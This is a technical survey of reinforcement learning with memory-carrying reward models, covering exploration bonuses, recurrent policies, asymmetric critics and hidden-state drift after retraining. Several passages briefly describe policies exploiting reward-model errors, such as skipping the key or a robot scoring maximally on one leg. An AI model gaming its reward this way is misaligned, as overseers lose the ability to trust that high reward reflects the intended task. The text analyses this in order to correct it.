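In 32-by-32-cell mazes with no goal, agents that saw the counts generally explored more of the map than agents trained on the same bonus that didn't see them. The same was true in a large three-dimensional world with continuous movement. Creus Castanyer and colleagues then added a goal that took 75 coordinated moves to reach. Agents without a bonus never reached it. Three of the algorithms came close to the best possible result, but only when the agent could see the counts. One of these used a recurrent policy, which could in principle have learned to count visits.

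Creus Castanyer and colleagues also showed directly that the policies use the memory. When they falsified the counts given to trained agents so that every cell except one appeared to have been visited, the agents headed for the remaining cell.

The same approach worked with a much larger memory. E3B, a bonus designed for environments such as those with image observations, summarizes everything the agent has seen during the episode in a matrix. In these experiments the matrix was 512 × 512 (262,144 numbers), and an additional neural network compressed it for the policy. In randomly generated mazes shown as images, only agents given the full matrix or its diagonal reached the goal consistently.

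Some of the gains may have other causes. The agents that saw the statistics had an extra network to process them, and the added size may have helped. When an agent sees only part of a maze, a record of where it has been also works as a map, which would be useful even without the bonus. The second explanation doesn't apply to the main grid-maze experiments, in which the agents saw the whole layout.

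The paper also compares SOFE with DeRL, an earlier method that trains one policy to explore and another to do the task. The two methods differ in much more than what the policy sees. The results are mixed. On the largest version of the DeepSea test, SOFE scored 0.42 and DeRL 0.10 when both used DQN. On the second-largest, DeRL scored 0.63 and SOFE 0.07 when both used PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm.

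A bonus may harm an agent that cannot see the bonus's memory. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) tested E3B on a task in which the agent must find an invisible path and stepping off the path resets the agent's position. None of their agents saw the E3B matrix. A memoryless agent succeeded in 6.2% of episodes without the bonus and 0.2% with it, but the bonus raised the success rate of all five types of agent with their own memory.

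This is weaker evidence than a comparison that changes only whether the policy sees the matrix. The agent needs to remember its path as well as which places still give a bonus, so a memoryless policy is at a disadvantage whether or not it sees the matrix. As Malegaonkar and colleagues point out, E3B can also change which policy is optimal, so part of the drop could come from agents that neglected the task to pursue the bonus.

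### Showing the policy which subgoal comes next

*ARM-FM* (Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) varied the reward and the policy's input separately. It used reward machines, which are finite-state machines that take events as input and output rewards. For a task with a locked door, such a machine could reward the agent for picking up the key, then for opening the door, then for reaching the goal. The machine's current node is its memory. A language model wrote the machines from task descriptions and gave each node a short instruction, such as "pick up a blue key". The policy received the current node's instruction as a vector.

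They trained a single agent on up to ten tasks at once in a grid world, with and without the machine's rewards and with and without the instruction:

| | Policy doesn't see the instruction | Policy sees the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| **Task's own reward only** | Fails as the number of tasks grows | Learns weakly, and gets worse quickly as tasks are added |
| **Machine's rewards added** | Learns several tasks, but struggles | Still has a high success rate with ten tasks |

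In the bottom row, the reward is the same and only the policy's input changes. Without the instruction, the agent earns rewards for completing subgoals but can't see which subgoal comes next, like the agent in the corridor that can't tell whether it has the key. In the top row, the instruction helps little because no reward depends on following it.

The results are averages of only three runs. The instruction also helps the agent work out which of the ten tasks it is facing, so the benefit in the bottom row comes from both knowing the task and remembering the agent's progress. Repeating the comparison on one task at a time would separate the two effects. Unlike these instructions, an LSTM's memory is not described in words. Creus Castanyer and colleagues found that instructions with similar meanings have similar vectors, even across tasks, which lets a policy reuse what it learned about one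 subgoal on another. Nothing in the training of a recurrent reward model gives its hidden state this property.

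## Giving the policy its own memory instead

A recurrent policy can keep its own record of the past instead of reading $h$. Since $h$ depends only on what the agent has observed and done, a policy that remembers enough of this history can work out $h$ itself. It doesn't need the reward model after training, but it has to learn both what to remember and how to act from the same rewards.

The policy may not need to remember much. In the three-cell corridor, two memory values are enough, even if the policy acts on its memory alone. A value of 0 means "go left" and 1 means "go right". The memory starts at 0, switches to 1 when the agent reaches L, and then stays at 1. The agent goes left, then right three times, and earns the maximum of 2. The rule also works when moves fail, because the memory doesn't switch until the agent has reached L.

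### Learning the memory and the policy together

Kar and colleagues train both parts at once. At each step, a network $\nu$ chooses a new memory value from the old value, the last action and the new observation. A second network $\phi$ then chooses the action from the memory value:

$$z_t \sim \nu(\,\cdot \mid z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t), \qquad a_t \sim \phi(\,\cdot \mid z_t).$$

The memory $z$ can take only a fixed number of values, and $\nu$ assigns a probability to each and draws one at random. Writing to memory is then a random choice, just like taking an action, and the same learning rule works for both. If $\theta$ stands for the parameters of both networks, the gradient of the expected return is

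$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \Big(\sum_{k \ge t} r_k\Big)\Big(\nabla_\theta \log \nu_\theta(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t) + \nabla_\theta \log \phi_\theta(a_t \mid z_t)\Big)\right].$$

The proof starts from the probability of an episode, which is a product of the environment's probabilities and the agent's. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The environment's terms don't depend on $\theta$, however much history they involve, so they disappear from the gradient. Rewards from before step $t$ are also removed, because the choices at step $t$ can't affect them.

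The resulting algorithm, ASMPG (Agent State-Markov Policy Gradient), repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the observations, memory values, actions and rewards.
2. For every step, add up the rewards from that step onwards.
3. Multiply this sum by the gradient of the log-probability of the memory value and the action chosen at that step.
4. Add the results and move the parameters a small distance in that direction.

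The corridor shows how ASMPG assigns credit to memory choices. Suppose the policy already follows the two-value rule, except that on its return to M it keeps the 1 only with probability $q$ and otherwise resets it to 0. If it keeps the 1, it earns 2. If it resets the memory, it goes left again and earns nothing. The expected return is $2q$, whose derivative is 2. ASMPG's average estimate for this choice is also $q \cdot 2 \cdot (1/q) = 2$, so it correctly increases $q$.

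Learning to use memory from scratch is harder. If $\phi$ chooses actions with the same probabilities for both memory values, the return doesn't depend on what the memory contains, and the gradient for $\nu$ is zero. If the memory values are also unrelated to the past, the gradient for $\phi$ doesn't push it to treat them differently. Random initial weights avoid this problem, but the learning signal can be weak at first. In the Key task, an agent might need to remember the key for 80 steps. A memory that keeps its value with probability 0.95 per step does so for all 80 steps only 1.7% of the time. The reward model's $h$, by contrast, already distinguishes the two situations when the policy starts to learn.

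Kar and colleagues' bound on the average squared gradient after $K$ updates also has a version for discounted rewards. This version is $1/\sqrt{K}$ times a constant that grows as $(1-\gamma)^{-3.5}$, which is 10 million for $\gamma = 0.99$. If the step sizes decrease at a suitable rate, the gradient converges to zero with probability 1. But the gradient is also zero at the deadlock described above if the policy uses the best fixed action probabilities, so convergence doesn't guarantee a useful memory.

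The guarantee also requires very small steps. For a policy stored as a table, with rewards of at most 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the formula limits the step size to about one four-millionth. The theorem doesn't cover Kar and colleagues' experiments, which used neural networks and Adam, an optimizer that adapts its step sizes, with a learning rate of 0.001.

### Five tests of a memory learned from reward

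Each of the five test environments hides something that the agent needs to know:

| Environment | What the agent observes | What it doesn't observe | Memory values |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheeseMaze | One of 7 symbols | Which of 11 positions it occupies | 8 |
| HallwayNavigation | Walls next to its cell | Its position in a 7 × 4 grid | 8 |
| HealthcareTreatment | A patient's current health | Accumulated toxicity and resistance to treatment | 3 |
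| MachineRepair | Whether a machine is healthy or degraded | Wear | 8 |
| VelocityOnlyCartPole | Speeds of a cart and the pole balanced on it | Position of the cart and angle of the pole | 4 |

In HealthcareTreatment, for example, aggressive treatment has the largest immediate benefit, but it adds the most toxicity and makes later treatments less effective. The episode ends with a reward of 50 if the patient recovers and a penalty of 50 if their health falls too low.

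Kar and colleagues compared ASMPG with two versions of an earlier method, approximate information states (AIS). AIS trains its summary of the past to predict rewards and future observations, and the two versions, AIS-KL and AIS-MMD, measure prediction error differently. After a million training steps with each of ten random seeds, ASMPG outperformed both versions in all five environments. It also had the highest median score when each run was scored at its best checkpoint. The results appear only as plots, which also show larger fluctuations for some ASMPG runs, especially in the two navigation tasks.

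ASMPG achieved this with a memory of only eight possible values (three bits), whereas the matching AIS summary had eight dimensions. The tuning may have favoured ASMPG, however, because Kar and colleagues chose its memory and network sizes separately for each environment but ran AIS with its standard settings. They also didn't compare ASMPG with an ordinary recurrent network trained on reward, so the experiments don't show whether it improves on that simpler option.

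In all five environments, the hidden information affects what happens next, so these are problems of partial observability with hand-written rewards. ASMPG's approach may have a larger advantage over prediction when the hidden information is a reward model's memory. Under the spectator condition, knowing about the key doesn't help predict the next state, so learning to predict observations doesn't train a policy to remember it. Only the part of AIS that predicts rewards would train the policy to remember the key.

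ASMPG has no critic, which makes its learning noisier. Kar and colleagues point out that a critic for their general problem would have to estimate values for whole histories, whose number grows exponentially, and that nobody knows how to do this efficiently. The problem is much easier when the reward model has a readable memory, because the environment state, $h$ and $z$ together contain everything that determines future rewards under the current policy.

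### What recurrent networks learn from reward

Earlier comparisons had found recurrent policies weaker than methods designed for particular kinds of partial observability. *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs* (Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov, 2021) attributed much of the gap to implementation. With carefully chosen architectures and settings, its recurrent agents learned faster and reached better final performance than six specialised methods on 18 of the 21 environments used to test those methods.

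Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026) argue in *Hidden States as Value Gradients* that a recurrent policy doesn't need to track a full belief about the environment's hidden state, as is usually assumed, but only the part that affects the best action. For a robot with continuous controls, this part is the gradient of the value function, which describes how the expected outcome would change if the robot's position or speed were slightly different. The two-value memory in the corridor likewise records only which way to go.

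Training on reward alone often didn't produce such a memory. On a stabilisation task where Leeftink and colleagues could compute the optimal gradients, most trained memories contained no more information about those gradients than a linear function of the environment state could provide. When they added an objective that trains the memory to match the gradient of the critic's value estimate, nearly all the memories exceeded that baseline, and policies for two simulated humanoid robots also improved. A good critic can therefore help a policy learn what to remember, which is a reason to give the critic more information than the policy has.

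### Letting only the critic read the reward model's memory

In an asymmetric actor-critic method, the critic receives information that the policy doesn't, which is possible because the critic is needed only during training. Here, the critic would receive $h$, while the policy would choose actions using the current state or its own memory.

Consider again the corridor policy that goes left at M with probability $p = 0.1$. A one-step critic that sees only the cell values going left at 0.16 and going right at 0.18, so it pushes the policy in the wrong direction. A critic that also sees $h$ separates the two visits to M:

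| Visit to M | Value of going left | Value of going right |
|---|---|---|
| First, without the key | 1.8 | 0 |
| Second, with the key | 0 | 2 |

Going left on the first visit earns no immediate reward, but the critic assigns a high value to the next situation, so fetching the key is credited right away. Each episode includes one first visit and, on average, 0.1 second visits. The gradient is therefore $1.8 - 0.1 \times 2 = 1.6$, which equals the slope of the expected return.

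If the critic's values also serve as the baseline, the variance of the gradient estimate falls only slightly in this example, from 25.9 to 20.5. Most of the noise remains because the policy rarely goes left.

The critic can't remove the limit that aliasing places on the policy. According to the table, left is better on the first visit and right on the second, but a memoryless policy must use the same action probabilities on both visits, so it still earns at most 0.5. To do better, the policy needs either $h$ or a memory of its own.

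If the policy has its own memory, the critic must take the agent's history into account too. Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, show that a critic given the environment's true state but not the agent's history must assign the same value to two agents in the same state, even though they may remember different things and so behave differently. They prove that for a policy with memory this value is generally not well defined, because it would require averaging over histories of every possible length. A critic given both the history and the state avoids this problem, and its values are correct on average for each history.

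They tested this on eight navigation tasks, with 20 runs of each method. In the two Heaven-Hell tasks, the agent reaches a fork with one good branch and one bad, and it can find out which is which by first visiting a priest. Only the agent whose critic took both history and state as input learned to solve these tasks. The state-only critic gave the same value to an agent at the fork whether or not it had visited the priest, so it couldn't reward the visit. Agents trained with the state-only critic failed completely on four of the eight tasks and were competitive on only one.

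For a recurrent policy trained on a reward with memory, the critic should therefore receive $(s, h, z)$. In principle, a critic that received the full history would not need $h$, because the history determines $h$ exactly. In practice, providing $h$ helps because the critic doesn't have to learn $\delta$ before it can estimate values.

Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025), in *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*, calculate how much such a critic can help. They bound the error of an ordinary critic, which sees only the agent's memory, by the sum of four terms:

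$$\varepsilon_{\text{learning}} + \varepsilon_{\text{approximation}} + \varepsilon_{\text{shift}} + \varepsilon_{\text{alias}}.$$

The learning error falls in proportion to $K^{-1/4}$, where $K$ is the number of critic updates. The approximation error depends on which functions the critic can represent, and the shift term comes from differences between the situations the critic trains on and those its targets refer to. The aliasing term measures how much the agent's memory leaves out about the true state, and more data doesn't reduce it. It contains the factor $2/(1-\gamma)$, which is 200 when $\gamma = 0.99$. The aliasing term is zero for a critic that also receives the true state.

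The result compares the learned policy only with the best policy that uses the same memory, so it doesn't show that this memory is adequate. The proof also assumes a fixed rule for updating the memory and a critic that is linear in its features. Another error term can grow because the critic may rate different actions highest in situations that the policy can't distinguish, as in the corridor.

### Sample cost, deployment and errors

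The three approaches differ in what the policy has to learn and in what it needs after training:

| | Policy reads $h$ | Recurrent policy | Recurrent policy, critic reads $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must learn what to remember | No | Yes | Yes, with help from the critic |
| Needed after training | Policy, $\delta$ and all the inputs of $\delta$ | Policy | Policy |
| A fault in $h$ after training | Can change the agent's actions | No effect | No effect |

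A policy that reads $h$ should usually need fewer samples than one that learns its own memory, since $h$ already contains the useful distinctions. The closest evidence comes from Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth's study of exploration bonuses, in which even a recurrent policy needed the visit counts as input to do well in the hardest maze. Those bonuses were hand-written, so the reduction in samples could differ for a learned reward.

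The strongest reason to use a recurrent policy is that it can be deployed without the reward model's memory module, which an augmented policy needs to run. A two-unit LSTM takes very little computation, but a large reward model that processes video could need more than the policy does. If some of the module's inputs exist only in a simulator, a critic can still use $h$ during training, but the recurrent policy may have to estimate $h$ from what a physical robot can measure, and its estimates will sometimes be wrong.

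Another way to avoid needing the reward model after training is to train a policy on $(s, h)$ first and then train a recurrent policy to copy it. Lambrechts and colleagues note that copying a policy that has privileged information is suboptimal in general, because the copy may lack information that the original used. This objection doesn't apply if the spectator condition holds and both policies observe the full state, since the copy can then reconstruct $h$ from its own history.

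Recurrent policies are less protected from errors in $h$ than the table suggests. If the reward model wrongly credits the agent with a key after any first move, as in the earlier example, the best recurrent policy also goes straight to R. However, the recurrent policy does not take $h$ as an input, so its observations stay the same if the memory module develops a fault after training or if retraining the reward model changes the encoding.

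### The cost of learning from someone with an internal state

Everything so far assumes the reward model already exists. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially Observed Reward-States in RLHF* examines how much human feedback an agent needs to learn the reward and the policy together when the person's internal state affects that feedback.

In this framework, the agent observes the environment's state, which follows ordinary Markov dynamics. The person also has an internal state $u$, such as amusement or frustration, which may depend on the whole history. The reward is $r(s, u, a)$, but the agent never sees $u$ or the reward. It receives feedback at $p$ of the $H$ steps in an episode, as either a good-or-bad verdict or a comparison between two episodes. The main theorems assume that the true reward function and the rule for $u$ belong to known function classes. They also assume that the history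 determines $u$ exactly, which excludes, for example, a mood caused by a bad night's sleep.

The agent may choose among history-dependent policies, and the paper includes an example where it needs one even if it knows the step number. The environment starts in state $s_1$, and a fair coin flip at every step decides whether the next state is $s_1$ or $s_2$. The agent succeeds if it plays action $a_2$ until $s_2$ first appears and $a_1$ from then on. A policy with memory can always succeed. But if the agent is in $s_1$ at the third step, it may have been there all along and need $a_2$, or it may have visited $s_2$ at the second step and need $a_1$. Each case occurs in a quarter of episodes, so a policy that sees only the state and the step number fails at least a quarter of the time.

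The paper measures learning by regret, the total reward lost over $T$ episodes compared with always using the best history-dependent policy. Its algorithm POR-UCRL keeps track of all the environment models and reward functions that are consistent with the data so far. In each episode, it follows the policy that would earn the most if the most favourable of these were true. With high probability, and ignoring logarithmic factors, its regret is at most of the order of

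$$\sqrt{T}\,\Big(p\,S\sqrt{HA} + \sum_{i=1}^{p} \sqrt{E_i\, C_i}\Big),$$

where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $E_i$ and $C_i$ are two measures of how complex the possible reward functions are at the $i$-th step with feedback. Since regret grows with $\sqrt{T}$, the average loss per episode falls by a factor of ten when the number of episodes grows a hundredfold.

The first term comes from having to learn how the environment behaves. Treating every history as a separate state would make this term exponential in $H$. With two states, two actions and ten steps, there are about a million histories, whereas $S\sqrt{HA}$ is about 9. The algorithm avoids this growth because the person's internal state doesn't affect the environment (the spectator condition), so what the algorithm learns about a move applies after every history.

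The second term can still be enormous. The paper's example is a combination lock with $H$ digits and $A$ options for each. If feedback comes only at the end, every algorithm has regret of at least order $\sqrt{A^H T}$. For a lock with four digits from 0 to 9, the agent may have to try 10,000 combinations. If it hears a click after each correct digit, it needs at most 40 tries, or somewhat more if some clicks are too faint to hear. POR-UCRL's guarantee doesn't improve with the clicks, because the algorithm learns the reward for each step separately. The paper proves a much better bound for GOLF, an algorithm that learns history-dependent action values and links each step to the next. The paper therefore recommends history-dependent value functions or actor-critic methods, with one network shared across all steps, when the person's internal state builds up step by step.

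An algorithm that only maximizes the margin in each comparison will compare its best policy with its worst, so half of the episodes people see will always be bad. The paper's solution is to compare only policies that could still be the best, and to choose the pair whose outcome is most uncertain. This gives regret of the same order as before.

The problem becomes harder if the environment's state is hidden as well. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study a learner that estimates the hidden state with an imperfect model and then fits a reward to people's comparisons. More comparisons reduce the sampling error, but not the error from the imperfect model. To stop that error from growing over time, their theorem requires

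$$(1-\kappa_P)(4 - 3\kappa_\Phi) < 1,$$

where $\kappa_P$ measures how quickly the environment forgets its previous hidden state and $\kappa_\Phi$ measures how similar the observations from different hidden states are. Both lie between 0 and 1. If a hidden fact never changes, such as possession of a key that the agent keeps for good, $\kappa_P$ is 0 and the left-hand side is at least 1. The guarantee then doesn't apply, although the estimates may still be accurate in practice. A reward model's $h$ avoids this difficulty when the agent can compute it directly from what it has observed.

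### Language models and shortened transcripts

For a language model, the state is usually the text so far and an action is the next piece of text. If the policy reads the whole transcript and the reward model reads nothing beyond it, the transcript determines the reward model's memory, $h$. Adding $h$ to the policy's input might then make learning easier, but it can't raise the best achievable reward.

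This changes when an agent works for so long that its transcript no longer fits in its context. In *SuffiCE* (2026), a study of agents that compress their context, the policy writes a summary once the transcript reaches a set length and continues from it. Suppose the user's first message forbids deleting files and the summary omits the rule. A reward model that reads the full transcript will penalise a deletion, but the policy can no longer distinguish this task from one where deletion is allowed. *ECHO* (2026), which also trains agents with limited contexts, explicitly separates the complete history from the context that the policy receives for each action.

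The policy that writes such a summary does the job of $\nu$ in ASMPG. A common training method, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), runs several attempts at the same task and scores each one by comparing its final reward with the group's average. All the text generated in an attempt shares that score, so a good summary gets credit for later success along with everything else in the attempt.

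*MemReader* (2026) trains a model to manage an agent's long-term memory, using GRPO to compare several decisions that start from the same memory state. *Mem-α* (2025) trains a model to build a memory, and both its policy and its estimate of how good an action was depend on the current memory.

The starting memory matters when comparing attempts. Suppose two attempts that start with a good memory earn 9 and 10, and two that start with a poor one earn 1 and 2. Compared with the overall average of 5.5, both attempts with the good memory look successful and both others look like failures. Comparing attempts that share a memory shows that the actions behind the 10 and the 2 were the better choices. But this comparison can't show that the good memory was worth having, so training also needs a signal for the earlier decisions that created that memory.

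A longer context isn't always better for learning. *Agent-R1* (2025), a framework for training language-model agents, compared three ways of building the context for a small model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A sliding window of recent text worked best, followed by the full history and then model-written summaries. The paper attributes the result to the cleaner learning signal from recent evidence and cautions against rejecting summaries in general. GSM8K problems are also short, so they rarely require an agent to remember an instruction from much earlier. If a task did require this, a sliding window would eventually drop the instruction, but the reward model could still score the agent on following it.

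## What happens when the reward model is retrained

A reward model trained only once, before policy training, reflects only the behaviour in its first batch of labelled episodes. The policy may later find behaviour that those episodes didn't contain. For example, if the reward model in the three-cell corridor treats any first move as picking up the key, the policy may learn to go straight to R. Labels on the new behaviour would expose the mistake, but correcting it means retraining the reward model, which also changes the memory the policy has learned to use.

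Retraining the reward model changes the network that computes the hidden state $h$. The same history can then produce a different $h$, while the policy still responds as if the values had their old meaning. This problem, called hidden-state drift, is different from the change in $h$ at every step of an episode, which the augmented state handles because the policy sees each new value.

Retraining can change three parts of the reward model at once:

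| Part | Example in the corridor | What the policy has to relearn |
|---|---|---|
| Reward $R$ | A move ending in R with the key earns 0.8 instead of 1 | Values, and perhaps the best actions |
| Update rule $\delta$ | The memory switches on only after a visit to L, instead of after any first move | Which actions lead to which memory |
| Encoding of $h$ | 0.9 used to stand for "has the key", and now −0.9 does | What each memory value means |

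Retraining can make the reward model more accurate by changing the reward and the update rule. It can also change how the hidden state is encoded, which doesn't improve accuracy but can ruin a working policy even if nothing else changes.

### The same rewards from a different memory

Take any function $\varphi$ that relabels the hidden states without merging two of them, and define a new reward model by

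$$\tilde h_0 = \varphi(h_0), \qquad \tilde\delta(\varphi(h), s, a) = \varphi(\delta(h, s, a)), \qquad \tilde R(s, a, \varphi(h)) = R(s, a, h).$$

The new model's memory starts at $\varphi(h_0)$. If it equals $\varphi(h_t)$ at step $t$, then by the middle equation it equals $\varphi(h_{t+1})$ at the next step, so the two memories stay related by $\varphi$ throughout the episode. The last equation then gives both models the same reward at every step, so they fit any set of labels equally well.

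In an LSTM, reversing the sign of a single unit produces such a pair of models. In the LSTM equations given earlier, unit $j$ has a cell value $c_j$ and an output $m_j$, and the new content for its cell is

$$ \tilde c_j = \tanh(w_j \cdot x + u_j \cdot m + b_j),$$

where $x$ contains the features of the current state and action, and $m$ is the previous output vector. The reversal takes two changes to the weights:

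1. Reverse the signs of $w_j$, $u_j$ and $b_j$, and of the unit's starting values if they aren't zero. Because $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$, the new content $\tilde c_j$ changes sign. The gates $f_j$, $i_j$ and $o_j$ keep their values, so $c_j$ and $m_j$ change sign too.
2. Reverse the sign of every weight that multiplies $m_j$, both inside the LSTM and in the part that outputs the reward. Each product stays the same, because $(-w)(-m_j) = w m_j$.

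The weight from unit $j$'s previous output to its own new content changes sign twice, so it keeps its original value. Only $c_j$ and $m_j$ change, while all the gates, the other units and the rewards stay the same.

For example, suppose a one-unit reward model for the corridor has $h = 0$ without the key and $h = 0.9$ with it. The policy treats $h > 0$ as "has the key", so at M it goes right if $h > 0$ and left otherwise. It always goes right at L and R.

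| Move | Before the reversal: cell and $h$ | Action | After the reversal: cell and $h$ | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (M, 0) | left | (M, 0) | left |
| 2 | (L, 0) | right | (L, 0) | right |
| 3 | (M, 0.9) | right | (M, −0.9) | left |
| 4 | (R, 0.9) | right | (L, −0.9) | right |
| **Total reward** | **2** | | **0** | |

The agent still fetches the key, but it no longer acts on having it. Checking the reward model's accuracy would not reveal the problem, because its predictions are identical before and after retraining. A policy that goes right at M when $h < 0$ would earn 2 again, so the new augmented state is as good as the old one once the policy adapts.

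### When the encoding is likely to change

The encoding is very likely to change if each round of training starts from fresh random weights. The usual random initialisation is equally likely to produce a set of weights or the same set with its signs reversed, and training preserves this symmetry. Two independently trained one-unit models that both learn the key rule will therefore use opposite signs half the time, even if they learn from the same labels.

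Larger memories have many more equivalent versions, because units can also swap places. An LSTM with $n$ units has $2^n \times n!$ versions that give identical rewards, which is 8 for two units and more than $10^{108}$ for 64. Independently trained networks usually also differ in other ways, since different memories can fit the same limited set of labels.

A sudden reversal is unlikely if training continues from the old weights in small steps. A one-unit memory has to pass through 0 to get from 0.9 to −0.9, and at 0 it doesn't record whether the agent has the key, so the model's predictions get worse. With several units, the information can move gradually from one unit to another without this loss of accuracy. The encoding may then change completely over many rounds, but the policy has time to adapt.

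Small weight changes can still cause large drift late in an episode, because the LSTM applies its update rule at every step. If a forget gate keeps 99% of a cell value per step, 45% of the value is left after 80 steps. If retraining lowers the gate to 98%, only 20% is left. A policy that goes to the treasure when this value exceeds 30% of its original size would then stop doing so.

Drift doesn't occur when the reward model's memory is a window of past steps and the policy sees the same window. The policy's input then consists of raw states and actions, which keep their meaning after retraining, even though the reward for a given window can change.

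### Why relabelling the rewards is not enough

Retraining also makes stored experience out of date. For reward models without memory, *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) recomputes the reward of every stored transition each time it updates the reward model. This lets it use Soft Actor-Critic, which learns from a replay buffer. Earlier work by Christiano and colleagues used on-policy algorithms, which learn from the current policy's experience and then discard it. These algorithms cope better with a changing reward but need much more experience.

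They tested this on a simulated four-legged robot, using 1,400 comparisons made by a program. Over ten runs, relabelling significantly improved performance. The full method, which also began with a period of exploration, matched agents trained on the true reward in three locomotion tasks. Relabelling is still used. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a reward model on a language model's preferences and relabels the whole buffer after every update.

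Collecting more experience would not cancel out the errors that relabelling removes. In *On Training in Imagination*, Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) prove that, for a basic policy-gradient method, reward errors that average to zero leave the gradient unbiased, whereas systematic errors bias it even when averaged over more trajectories. The error in a reward from an outdated model is systematic, because the transition carries the same wrong reward every time the learner draws it.

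In PEBBLE, the reward depends only on the current step, so each transition can be relabelled separately when the reward model is retrained. If the reward model has memory, the buffer contains transitions $((s, h), a, r, (s', h'))$. The hidden states $h$ and $h'$ come from the old model, so they are out of date after retraining, as is $r$.

One shortcut is to compute the new reward from the old hidden state. Suppose the old corridor model gives $h/0.9$ for a move into R, and the new model, after the sign reversal, gives $-h/0.9$. A stored move with the key has $h = 0.9$, so the shortcut gives it a reward of −1 instead of 1, which ranks the best transitions in the buffer as the worst.

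The other mistake is to compute the correct new rewards but leave the old hidden states in the buffer. Suppose the old model encodes "no key" as −0.9 and "has the key" as 0.9, and the new model does the reverse. The input (M, 0.9) then means "has the key" in old transitions and "no key" in new ones. Going right earns 1 in the old transitions and 0 in the new ones, and the learner fits an average of the two, so there is aliasing again even though each model's memory was complete.

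The hidden states have to be recomputed from the beginning of each episode:

1. Set the memory to the new model's $h_0$.
2. Run the new $\delta$ through the stored states and actions in order.
3. At each step, replace $h$, $h'$ and $r$ in the stored transition.

The buffer has to keep whole episodes in order. Most buffers delete the oldest transitions when they are full, which can remove the start of an episode and leave the rest. The later hidden states then can't be recomputed exactly, so the buffer should delete complete episodes instead.

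Recomputing the hidden states usually takes little computation. For Lunar Lander, Early and colleagues used a buffer of 100,000 transitions, which holds 200 episodes of the full 500 steps. A computer can process the episodes in parallel, so recomputing every hidden state takes 500 LSTM steps on a batch of 200. An ensemble requires this for every member. A reward model that processes video would need far more computation.

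Even after the old data is correctly relabelled, the networks still have the weights they learned from the old labels. In PEBBLE, the value network's inputs keep their meaning when the reward changes, so its old weights are a reasonable starting point. When the inputs include the reward model's hidden state, retraining can change what that state means, and the value network may then assign the value of having the key to situations without it. The value network should therefore train on the relabelled buffer before the policy collects more experience.

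The agent may also explore too little to recover quickly. Early and colleagues' DQN agents gradually reduced their rate of random actions over the first 200 episodes, then kept it at 5%. If the reward model changed at episode 300, an agent on this schedule would rarely try anything new, so exploration may need to increase after each retraining.

### Stored states and burn-in

Agents that learn their own memory have a similar problem. *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2019) studied it in an agent called R2D2. Many copies of the agent collect experience while a central learner updates the network, so the memory values recorded during play come from older weights. When the learner later replays a sequence, the recorded values differ from those its current network would produce.

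Replaying every episode from the start would solve this, but it is slow, and the steps within an episode are closely related, which makes for less varied training batches. There are cheaper ways to set the memory at the start of a replayed sequence:

- **Zero state:** start from an empty memory, whatever happened earlier in the episode.
- **Stored state:** start from the memory value recorded during play.
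- **Burn-in:** run the current network over the first part of the sequence only to update its memory, and learn from the rest.

Kapturowski and colleagues measured how much an outdated memory distorts the network's estimates of action values. Starting the memory from zero caused the largest distortion, and combining a stored state with burn-in worked best. The complete agent, R2D2, quadrupled the previous best result on a set of 57 Atari games, but it also differed from earlier agents in other ways.

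Burn-in works to the extent that the memory loses its old content. If a cell keeps a fraction $f$ of its value at each step, and the new content it receives doesn't depend on that value, an error in the starting value shrinks to $f^k$ of its size after $k$ steps. After 40 steps, 1.5% of the error remains if $f = 0.9$, and 67% remains if $f = 0.99$.

Burn-in fails when the reward model needs information from before the replayed sequence, such as whether the agent has picked up a key. Suppose the agent picks up the key at step 20, and the learner replays steps 50 to 90. If the hidden state starts at zero, no amount of burn-in within that sequence can show that the agent has the key. A stored state contains this information, but in the old model's encoding. If retraining reversed the sign of that encoding, the new model would start from the wrong value and keep it for the rest of the episode.

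R2D2's stored states are useful because its network changes in small steps, so the states are only slightly out of date. Its memory and the layers that use it also learn together, so an update that changes the memory can also adjust those layers to match. A reward model, by contrast, is trained on labels, and its training doesn't take into account how the policy has learned to use $h$.

The reward model's memory is easier to handle than R2D2's in one respect. R2D2 has to train its memory on the replayed sequences, while a policy that reads $h$ needs only the values of $h$, which can be recomputed once after each round of retraining and then used in random batches as before.

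### Remedies and their costs

Whatever the remedy, the wrapper should switch reward models only between episodes, because after a mid-episode switch the new $\delta$ starts from a value that the old $\delta$ produced.

| Remedy | Can new labels change the reward? | Can they change what the memory records? | Does the policy's input keep its meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the whole model | No | No | Yes |
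| Freeze the memory and retrain the reward output | Yes | No | Yes |
| Update from the old weights | Yes | Yes | Roughly, if the updates are small |
| Use a slowly moving copy | Yes, with a delay | Yes, with a delay | Roughly |
| Retrain in rare rounds | Yes | Yes | Only between rounds |
| Map new coordinates onto old ones | Yes | Yes, but the policy sees only what the map preserves | Roughly |
| Use a recurrent policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |

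*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* trains its reward model on a fixed set of labels and freezes it while the policy learns. This prevents drift, but it also prevents correction of errors that the policy later finds and exploits. Labels collected during training can help correct such errors. Lee and colleagues used 200 human comparisons to teach a simulated two-legged robot to walk on both legs, while an agent trained on the benchmark's hand-written reward got the maximum score by using only one. They compared against a hand-written reward, so the result doesn't measure how much worse a frozen learned reward would do.

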